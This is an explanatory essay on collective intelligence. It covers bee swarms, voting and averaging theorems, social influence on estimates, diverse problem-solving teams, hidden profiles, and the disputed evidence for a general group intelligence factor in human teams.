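# Does intelligence belong to individuals or to groups? Collective intelligence and the goals of many interacting agents

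## What would it mean for a group to be intelligent?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to do better than its members would do working apart. Biologists use the term for ant colonies and flocks of pigeons, psychologists for committees and work teams, and computer scientists now for teams of AI agents. Most of those agents run on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, reason in words and can act on the world when given tools. In all these fields, a group sometimes solves a problem that no member could solve alone, and researchers then find it hard to say whose intelligence solved it.

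House-hunting honeybees are a well-studied case. In late spring or early summer a strong colony divides, and a swarm of up to 10,000 bees settles on a branch while it looks for a new home. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino explained in American Scientist in 2006 that only a few hundred of these bees, the scouts, search. They find a dozen or more cavities and advertise them to one another by dancing, and the swarm prepares to leave once enough scouts have gathered at one site.

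Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how good these choices are. On a nearly treeless island off the coast of Maine, they offered each of five swarms five nest boxes. Four held 15 litres, which bees will accept, and one held 40 litres, which they clearly prefer. Four of the five swarms chose the large box, which would happen by chance about six times in a thousand. In one trial the scouts found the large box last, nearly four hours after finding a mediocre one, but the swarm still chose the large box. The queen was in a small cage throughout, so she cannot have led the search.

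Something in this process deserves to be called clever. It might be the scout, which can tell a good cavity from a poor one, or the swarm, which covers far more ground than any scout. We could also credit natural selection, which shaped the rules that scouts follow. We need definitions to choose among these answers.

### Agents, goals and intelligence

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in ways that its goals can explain. A goal is an objective that the agent acts to achieve. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must have something like beliefs about how things are, something like desires about how they should be, and a capacity to act on its desires in line with its beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks there meets all three.

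Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences, and an agent can pursue a goal without it. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model of house-hunting ants in which each ant accepts or rejects a nest site by a simple threshold and never compares sites. The model still reproduces the choices of real colonies.

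The most widely used definition of intelligence in AI research comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which gathered definitions from psychologists and extracted what they had in common. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks and surroundings. In its framework, an agent receives observations and rewards from its environment, responds with actions, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is to guess "one" every time, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a number of rounds and changes the guess.

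Legg and Hutter do not specify how the player works internally, so three people who settled each guess by a vote could be the player without changing the mathematics. They also observe that practically all definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual, but this is a habit of the field that their formula does not depend on.

The definition is demanding because of the words "wide range". A swarm that picks good nests has shown skill at only one task, which falls short of intelligence in this sense. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents Legg and Hutter's definition alongside one by Wang, who defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By Wang's definition, a group that performed superbly by following a fixed routine would hardly count as intelligent.

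The word "emergence" causes as much confusion as "intelligence". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain it as a relation between two descriptions of one system. A property is emergent when a shorter, large-scale description predicts what the system will do without tracking its parts. For example, engineers predict the flow of water from quantities such as pressure and total mass, and ignore the individual molecules. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. Emergence need not be sudden or surprising, although writers on AI often use the word that way. Krakauer and colleagues also insist that a claim of emergence must identify the local mechanism, not just a striking large-scale pattern.

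In *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) argue that an intelligence is collective only if its parts themselves have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their surroundings, and this is central to the intelligence of the whole. Scout bees meet this condition, unlike transistors. Emergence alone is not enough, since every brain and every computer consists of many simple parts.

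### Performance, adaptation and goals

Someone who calls a group intelligent may mean any of three things. The first is that the group performs better than its members. The second is that the group's behaviour improves with experience in ways its members could not manage, whether or not any member learns. The third is that the group has goals of its own. An emergent goal is an aim that explains a group's behaviour although nobody gave it to the members and none of them holds it. A group agent is a group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent. List counts firms and states as plausible group agents, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street. List also excludes workers on strike, and explains their joint action through the individuals.

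The nest-box experiment supports some of these claims better than others. Seeley and Buhrman compared swarms with chance, not with lone scouts, so even the performance claim assumes that a single bee would choose worse. That assumption calls for some caution, because *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that earlier researchers found colonies beat single ants on a difficult perceptual task, while single ants did better on an easy one. The experiment did not test adaptation, because each swarm chose only once. The swarm does act as if it wanted a roomy cavity, but so does each scout, who dances longer and faster for a 40-litre box than for a 15-litre one, so the experiment gives no reason to call this goal emergent.

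A group may answer questions more accurately than any of its members without learning anything or pursuing a goal as a group. This can happen when three strangers who have never met answer a quiz separately and a clerk records the majority answer to each question. A group can also pursue a goal without doing better than an individual. Teams that run mutual funds pursue returns as plainly as any single manager does, but *Effort and Performance* cites evidence that team-run funds do no better than funds with one manager, and sometimes do worse.

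A group can also improve without becoming very good. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, trained language-model agents on their own group's discussions. In one set-up, the group became more accurate but its members scored the same as before when working alone. The group still fell below the strictest standard described in the next part of this section. The training changed every member, so the members did learn something even though their solo ability stayed the same. Memory is a clearer example of how a group itself can adapt. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, point out that a group whose members copy from one another can keep information for longer than any member lives.

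A clear, small example of a goal that no part holds comes from machine learning. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses a common type of learning program with two components. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only objective is to predict accurately. An "actor" looks for the action that the critic rates highest. Neither component has the reward itself as its objective, yet the pair behaves like a single agent that seeks reward.

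Discussions of advanced AI often fail to distinguish a group's performance from its goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, presents coordination among many AI agents as a route to superhuman ability, and in the same passage suggests that fully automated corporations could become group agents with beliefs and goals distinct from their members'. Both claims may be true, but each needs its own evidence, because a very capable team might have no aims beyond those its owner assigned, and a group with alarming aims of its own might be incompetent.

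### What a group has to beat

The performance claim needs a comparison, and researchers use several. The most lenient compares the group with its average member, and a stricter one compares it with its best member. *Collective intelligence in teams* calls beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy. Even a group that achieves strong synergy may owe much of its success to one person. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, found that the rule most conducive to strong synergy was to identify the best member and build on that member's work.

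Two further standards use members who never communicate. One takes a majority vote of their answers, and the other counts the group as successful if any member is right. For example, three members might each be right 60% of the time and make independent errors, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

| Standard | Calculation | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | each is right 60% of the time | 0.600 |
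| Best member | all three are equally good | 0.600 |
| Majority vote of separate members | 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 | 0.648 |
| At least one member right | 1 − 0.4³ | 0.936 |

The vote is right when all three members are right (probability 0.216) or exactly two are (0.432). That makes it right 64.8% of the time, almost five percentage points more than a single member's 60%, without any discussion. When members differ in skill, though, a vote can be less accurate than the best member. If the three are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the vote is right 65% of the time, which is better than the average member but worse than the best.

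The figure of 0.936 is the highest accuracy the group can reach if its three members answer separately and some procedure then picks one of their answers, whether that procedure is a vote, a coin toss or a wise judge who reads everybody's reasoning. In the other 6.4% of cases all three answers are wrong, so even the judge has no correct answer to pick. He et al. prove the general result that no rule for selecting among the answers of n independent members can beat the chance that at least one is right. If each member answers a question correctly with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A group that reliably scores 0.95 must therefore have produced, through interaction, some correct answers that its members would not have given separately.

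A group that scores 0.80 may also have gained a great deal from discussion, but its score alone cannot prove this, because someone good at choosing among the members' separate answers could have matched it. The bound also applies only when the group must choose one of its members' answers. If the group can average them instead, three wrong guesses at the weight of an ox can produce the right weight without any discussion.

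Independence also matters because members often have correlated errors, meaning they tend to fail on the same questions. If all three always did, the vote and the "at least one right" figure would both fall to 0.60. The bar also drops in a hidden profile, psychologists' term for a problem whose solution requires facts that are split among the members. Members working separately are then seldom right, so a group that simply pools its facts can clear the bar easily. Researchers therefore have to measure the bar for each problem rather than rely on the formula alone.

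A common definition does not distinguish between these standards. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result that surpasses the best individual acting alone. If the best individual is one person judged over the whole quiz, the group in the example has to beat only 0.60, which it can do by voting. But if the best individual is whoever happened to be right on each question, the group has to beat 0.936.

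A fair comparison also requires equal effort. As Pilgrim and colleagues note, groups start with more senses, memory and processing power than one member has. They also have to communicate, and the work this takes can grow rapidly with group size. Suppose the three members' discussion takes as much work as five separate attempts. The group should then be compared with five members working apart, for whom a vote gives 0.683 and "at least one right" gives 0.990. The group that scored 0.95 no longer passes the strictest test. This equal-budget comparison matters a good deal for AI teams, which can use many times the computation of a single agent.

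The Psychologist reported a 2006 study by Laughlin, Hatch, Silver and Boh in which groups of three or more beat the best of an equal number of individuals at letters-to-numbers problems, puzzles in which solvers work out which digit each letter stands for. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

### Three positions

Individualists hold that intelligence belongs to individuals and that groups merely combine it. A parallel view about action goes back at least to Lewis in 1948. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) recounts his argument that only individuals act and that talk of collective agency is shorthand for many individual acts.

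Collectivists hold that intelligence belongs to groups, and that individuals draw on it through language, tools and inherited knowledge. The sociologist Émile Durkheim took a similar view in 1912, when he traced human logical thought to society.

On a third view, intelligence exists at several levels, from cells to organisms to groups, and researchers have to test for it at each level separately. Millhouse and colleagues cite the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who call it "cognition all the way down". On this view, showing that a scout bee is a capable agent does not settle whether the swarm is one too.

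## How can a group judge better than its members?

A group can improve on its members' separate answers by voting, averaging guesses, or pooling facts that different members know. Voting and averaging need no conversation because they work by letting members' mistakes offset one another. Pooling facts requires members to talk, and groups are surprisingly bad at it.

### Voting

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. Every member is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and the members' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority of a larger group is then more likely to be right, and that its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. (The theorem compares groups with odd numbers of members, so that ties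 cannot occur.)

If each of n members is right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick which k members are right. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from the 64.8% calculated earlier for three members to about 75% for 11 and about 98% for 101. In a large group, the share of correct votes is usually close to 60%, so it rarely falls below half. Even if each member is right only 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74% of the time. When members are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single member. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right only about 25% of the time.

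Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but it does not make errors independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may mislead them all.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of trials, and each juror is right 70% of the time in those trials. In the other 20%, the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right only 20% of the time. A juror is still right in 60% of all trials (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a jury of 11 is right about 74% of the time, almost as often as before. But a huge jury is right only 80% of the time, because it nearly always reaches the correct verdict when the evidence is sound and the wrong one when it isn't. Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared evidence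 that can mislead. In their version, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at a point that depends on how often the shared evidence points the right way.

The other assumptions matter less. If members differ in skill, adding weak ones can make the majority worse, so a small committee may be best. With more than two options, members don't have to be right even half the time. List and the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer in a very large group is almost certainly correct if members vote independently and each is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

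### Averaging

When the answer is a number, a group can average its guesses. In a famous example, visitors to a 1906 livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 of the entry cards. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

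Galton's figures contained small mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the middle guess was 1,208. The mean of all the guesses was exactly the ox's weight.

Retellings have exaggerated this story. The worksheets record one competitor who guessed 1,197, which beat the median and tied with the mean, yet Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, write that the median beat every individual estimate. The crowd was also less ordinary than the story suggests. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of cattle for a living.

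An average does well for a reason that has nothing to do with oxen:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean, so it measures how much members disagree. To derive the identity, we write each member's error as the error of the group's average plus the member's distance from that average. Squaring this sum and averaging it over all members gives the group's squared error plus the variance, because the distances from an average add up to zero and the cross terms disappear. The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem.

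Suppose the true value is 100 and three members guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110.

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Distance from average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 400 | −30 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 2,500 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Mean | 10 | 967 | 0 | 867 |

The average misses by 10, so its squared error is 100, which equals 967 − 867. The crowd does much better than its average member, but worse than its best member, who was exactly right. The identity guarantees only that a crowd never does worse than its average member by squared error, because a variance cannot be negative.

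Disagreement helps a crowd when it puts guesses on both sides of the truth, but more disagreement can also make the crowd less accurate. If the third member guesses 170 instead of 150, the variance rises from 867 to 1,489, but the average moves to about 117 and the crowd's squared error nearly triples. If the members instead guess 110, 130 and 150, all of them are too high, and their average is off by 30, the same as their average individual error. In Galton's competition, the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and the errors above and below the true weight cancelled completely.

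The guarantee can also be nearly useless. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment, described below, in which students estimated Switzerland's population density. Their mean answer was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Across six such questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21.3% of the time. The identity still holds. A few enormous guesses raised both the mean and the average squared error, so the crowd's squared error was below that average, but so were most individuals' squared errors.

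Lorenz and colleagues got far better results by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, which reduces the influence of extreme values. For population density, this method gave 132. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer to the truth than an individual's guess 77.1% of the time. Whether this crowd was wise therefore depended on which average the researchers used.

### The limit set by correlated errors

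Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between members. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and averages zero over many questions, and any two members' errors have correlation r. The variance of the group average's error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors of n members have mean zero, variance σ² and pairwise correlation r, the error of their average estimate has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent errors (r = 0) this is σ²/n, so a correlated group is as accurate as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent members. When r is positive, this effective number approaches 1/r as n grows but never exceeds it.

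| Members | Effective number, r = 0 | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Limit | none | 10 | 3.3 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten members' judgments achieves most of the reduction in error that averaging a thousand would. It can then be better to recruit someone less accurate who makes different mistakes. Suppose two members' errors each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.9. Their average has an error variance of 0.95, hardly better than either alone. Replacing the second member with someone whose errors have variance 1.5 but are independent of the first's lowers the average's error variance to 0.63. This also applies to teams of language models, which often make the same mistakes.

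### Hearing other people's estimates

When people hear one another's guesses, their own guesses tend to converge. This makes their errors more correlated, but it may also correct some of them. To test which effect is larger, Lorenz and colleagues studied 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Between estimates, students saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them no reason to conform.

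When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value also tended to move from the middle of the range of answers towards its edge, which made the answers a less reliable guide to where it lay. Yet these students became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers. The authors concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

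Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, found this surprising, because in earlier research people who received statistics or arguments from their group had become more accurate. Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask whose accuracy the researchers measured. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the averaging identity before and after a discussion and subtract:

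change in average individual error = change in group error + change in variance

If the group's squared error stays the same while its members' guesses converge, the members' average squared error must fall. In the example above, suppose all three members hear the group's average and adopt it. The group's squared error is still 100, but the members' average squared error falls from 967 to 100. Even if they settled on 120, which is worse than their original average, their average squared error would fall to 400. The member who had guessed 100 would become less accurate in both cases.

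Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six earlier studies, including that of Lorenz and colleagues. Estimates became more alike in 90% of trials. People who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average had become less accurate. But in groups built around one highly connected person, members did no better than chance when the group's average got worse.

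Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested the effect of such arrangements in 2017. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) explains the reasoning with a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. The group converges on the mean of its first guesses if everyone has equal influence, but on something close to one person's guess if that person has far more influence than the rest.

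In the experiment, people answered estimation questions, such as how many gumballs a jar held, before and after they saw other participants' answers. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate, a better result than the model predicts for people of equal influence. This happened because people with better estimates tended to revise them less, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs. In networks with one central person, the group's average was as likely to get worse as to improve.

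Whether equal influence is best depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those in Zurich and those of Becker and his co-authors. Groups did better with equal influence when the first guesses were spread fairly evenly around their middle, and with concentrated influence when a few guesses were wildly high. A plain average gives every wild guess full weight, whereas an influential person picked at random is unlikely to have made one. Most of the questions in these experiments produced lopsided guesses.

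Pilgrim and Becker show that in principle even a skilled member should always listen to the group, provided the member doesn't listen too much. If an expert's errors are independent of the group's, the best weight for the expert's own estimate is the group's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For example, an expert with an error variance of 1, facing a group whose combined estimate has a variance of 4, should give the group's estimate a weight of 20%, which reduces the expert's error variance from 1 to 0.8. In the reanalysed experiments, the most accurate quarter of participants also tended to improve, although the authors caution that this quarter may include few real experts.

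### Diverse groups against the best problem solvers

A group can average its members' guesses, but it can't get a good bridge by combining half of one design with half of another. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, asked whom to recruit for problems like bridge design. They simulated solvers searching a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value up to 100. Each solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 2, 5 and 9, for instance, looked two places ahead, then five, then nine. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its steps led to one.

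Hong and Page scored every possible solver working alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Each team worked as a relay, with one member starting where another had stopped, until nobody could find a higher value. On average, the random team's final values were a couple of points higher. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so when one got stuck, its teammates usually did too.

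They also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, but that somebody in the population can improve on any other solution. If the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large random team will then almost certainly outperform an equally large team of the best individuals. The proof relies on the pool containing many copies of each type of solver. The "best" team then consists of copies of one solver and gets stuck wherever that solver does. The random team contains every type, so some member can always improve on a solution that isn't yet the best.

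The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. If, for any imperfect solution, someone can improve it, then a team that includes everyone will obviously reach the best solution, while a team of identical members may not. Thompson also argued that the simulation shows a benefit of random selection rather than diversity.

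The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection helps in the model because it produces a varied set of methods. Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues tested the simulation's assumptions in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). On Hong and Page's ring, a solver can't use the value of one position to predict the values of its neighbours, so a solver that does well on one ring has little advantage on the next. When the researchers gave nearby positions similar values, solvers that did well on one problem were more likely to do well on others, and teams of the best solvers could beat the diverse ones.

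Thompson is right that the theorem gives no general reason to prefer diverse teams to able ones, but it is still useful for understanding when diversity helps. Members must get stuck in different places, and the team must be able to recognise a better solution when somebody finds it. The model assumes the second condition by letting every solver see the same true values, but real committees often disagree about which proposal is better. Evidence from people is limited. Salminen (2012), in *Collective Intelligence in Humans*, cites one experiment in which diverse groups outperformed high-ability ones, and asks whether that finding was unusual.

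### Pooling facts

Votes and averages combine the answers members already have. In a hidden profile, where the decisive facts are split among the members, those answers may all be wrong. Imagine four people choosing between candidates A and B. A has eight good points and B has four. Each person knows all four of B's good points but only two of A's, a different two for each person. So all four vote for B. They can discover that A is better only by telling one another what they know.

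In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student-body president, one of whom was the best according to the full set of facts. When every student had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the facts so that the best candidate looked weaker to each student, only 18% of groups chose that candidate, although each group still had all the facts between its members.

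Stasser and Titus later used probability to explain part of this failure. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Discussion therefore tends to repeat what everyone knew at the start, even if nobody is hiding anything. The gap is wider in larger groups, because more people can mention each shared fact but still only one can mention each unshared fact. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with split facts were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information.

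Sharing all the facts does not always lead a group to the right choice. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) let people form a preference from part of the evidence and then gave them the rest as a written record of a discussion. Many kept their original choice, partly because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members began with different preferences solved more hidden profiles than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody initially favoured the right candidate. The groups that began in disagreement discussed the facts for longer and brought up more of those that only one member knew.

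## Do human groups have a general intelligence of their own?

A committee that votes wisely may be bad at brainstorming, so success at one kind of problem does not show that a group can achieve goals across a wide range of tasks. Individual people do seem to have this broad ability. In 2010, researchers at several American universities reported that groups have it too, and psychologists have argued about the claim ever since.

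The idea comes from IQ testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means scores on one test do not help predict scores on another. They then use factor analysis to find the weighted total of the scores that explains as much of the variance between people as possible. They call this total the general factor, or g, and it is mainly what IQ tests measure. It typically explains 30–50% of the variance, and any further factors explain much less.

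### The 2010 experiments

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied this method to 699 people working in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on varied tasks. The researchers analyzed each group's scores for brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral reasoning, planning a shopping trip and typing. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer, so the researchers could test whether the earlier scores predicted success at a new task.

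Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. The first factor explained 43% of the variance and the next only 18%. The researchers called the first the collective intelligence factor, or c. In a second study, which tested 152 groups of two to five members, the figures were similar, at 44% and 20%.

Surprisingly, c had little to do with the members' own intelligence. Across both studies, it correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the highest scorer. Each of these measures therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variance in c (the square of the correlation). In the first study, c predicted the checkers results fairly well (0.52), while average intelligence barely did (0.18). In the architectural design task that ended the second study, intelligence correlated with scores at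 0.33 among 63 people who worked alone, but a group's average intelligence correlated with its score at only 0.18.

The first study was too small to show that members' intelligence hardly matters. With 40 groups, the correlation of 0.19 between average intelligence and c is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47.

### How much does the factor explain?

The figure of 43% sounds as good as the results of IQ tests, but it depends heavily on the number of tasks. If a researcher gives groups k tasks and every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains this share of the variance:

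(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.28, a single factor explains 42% of the variance, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. With five unrelated tasks it would explain 20%, and chance patterns in a small sample push that figure up. The researchers' own check against chance set a threshold of about 28%, and c was well above it. But if they had used 50 tasks with the same average correlation, c would have explained only 29%. When they used a method that counts only the variance the tasks share, the figure for c fell to 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

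The factor also fits some tasks much better than others. In the first study, c correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but at only 0.42 with moral reasoning and 0.38 with brainstorming. It accounted for 74% of the variance in puzzle scores and 14% of the variance in brainstorming. A group's c score was therefore a good predictor of its puzzle results but a poor predictor of how many ideas it would produce.

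In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks. They argued that even the modest correlations between tasks might be inflated, because some groups seemed to be making little effort, and a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything. Members also bring the same abilities to every task, so a group with one very able member may do well on all of them without having any ability of its own.

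Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that their critics had misinterpreted the evidence about individual tasks, and that the data supported neither explanation of the correlations. They agreed that researchers needed better measures of collective intelligence.

### Is it just the members' IQ?

In 2017, Bates and Gupta more directly challenged the idea that groups have a separate general intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in c between groups. If that result holds in general, c mostly reflects the general intelligence (g) of a group's members.

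Much of the gap between 80% and less than 4% probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta gave their groups tests that measure g in individuals, such as matrix puzzles, in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern. Woolley and colleagues chose theirs from a scheme that classifies group work by the kind of coordination it needs. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study by Rowe, Hattie and Munro of 85 Australian university students in 29 groups, used both kinds of task. Average IQ correlated at 0.69 with a group's score on matrix puzzles, but at only 0.24 with its total score on five tests, which also covered vocabulary, brainstorming and memory for a short film. So members' IQ apparently matters much more when a group takes something like an IQ test than when it does other tasks.

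The way researchers form groups also makes IQ look less important. Among individuals, IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If people join groups of three at random, the standard deviation of the groups' average IQ is 15/√3, or about 8.7 points. Because the groups differ less in IQ than individuals do, IQ accounts for less of the variation in their performance. A company that put its best engineers in one team and its weakest in another would probably see a much larger effect of IQ. Most of these experiments also use short IQ tests, which add random error and further lower the correlation between IQ and group performance.

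Evidence from outside this debate supports the importance of IQ. Rowe and colleagues cite meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, that put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.31. In their own 2021 meta-analyses, which covered only experiments on c, performance on a later task correlated at 0.26 with c and only 0.06 with average IQ. But the IQ figure came from just five samples, and they warned against concluding from the comparison that c is the better predictor.

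### What makes some groups better than others?

Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c, the measure of a group's general intelligence, although Woolley and colleagues had expected them to. The highest-scoring groups had socially perceptive members, shared speaking time evenly and included more women. Later studies have supported some of these findings better than others.

The researchers measured social perceptiveness with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes. A group's average score correlated with c at 0.26. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that the test predicts c equally well in groups that work online, which suggests that it measures something broader than skill at reading faces. But Bates and Gupta found that it had no influence on groups' general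 performance and only a modest effect on one task. Rowe and colleagues also report a failure to replicate, but their correlation between perceptiveness and total group score was 0.27, almost the same as the original. The result was not statistically significant because they had only 29 groups, so it is hardly evidence against the earlier finding.

The evidence for turn-taking is weaker. In 2010, some of the groups wore electronic badges that recorded who was speaking, and c was lower where a few people dominated (a correlation of −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). This makes sense for hidden profiles, where a quiet member may hold a decisive fact. But when Rowe and colleagues counted turns from transcripts, the less even groups did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19. That result was not significant on its own, but its difference from −0.41 is hard to attribute to chance.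 Even if the original correlation is real, the cause could run the other way, since a struggling group may leave the talking to whoever seems to know what to do.

The most publicized finding was that groups with a larger share of women had higher c, with a correlation of 0.23, mostly because women scored higher on the eyes test. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a much larger analysis by the same research group, again found that groups with more women did better and that social perceptiveness accounted for the link. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17, but had too few groups to rule out a small positive effect. If perceptiveness explains the link, a manager would do better to select for it directly than to use the share of women as a proxy.

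Among the broader influences that Riedl and colleagues compared, how a group worked together predicted c best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's make-up. This gives individual skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

### Similar data, different conclusions

Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a general factor, c. It explained 44% of the variance on average and predicted performance on tasks outside the test. This is by far the largest body of evidence for c, but it is not independent. Rowe and colleagues point out that all 22 studies came from the same research group and used its online set of tests, and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which had reached different conclusions.

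*Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no collective intelligence factor, or c, in groups that communicated by computer. By late 2019, researchers had tried to reproduce c in 19 samples, seven of them tested by teams with no connection to Woolley. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. This pattern is a reason to doubt c, but it doesn't disprove it, because the independent teams often used different tasks and about four in five of all the samples were too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.26.

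The underlying correlations are in fact remarkably similar on both sides of the dispute.

| Study | Groups | Average correlation between tasks | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, first study | 40 | 0.28 | One general factor |
| Riedl and colleagues | 1,356 | 0.27 | One general factor |
| Rowe and colleagues | 29 | 0.26 | Two factors |

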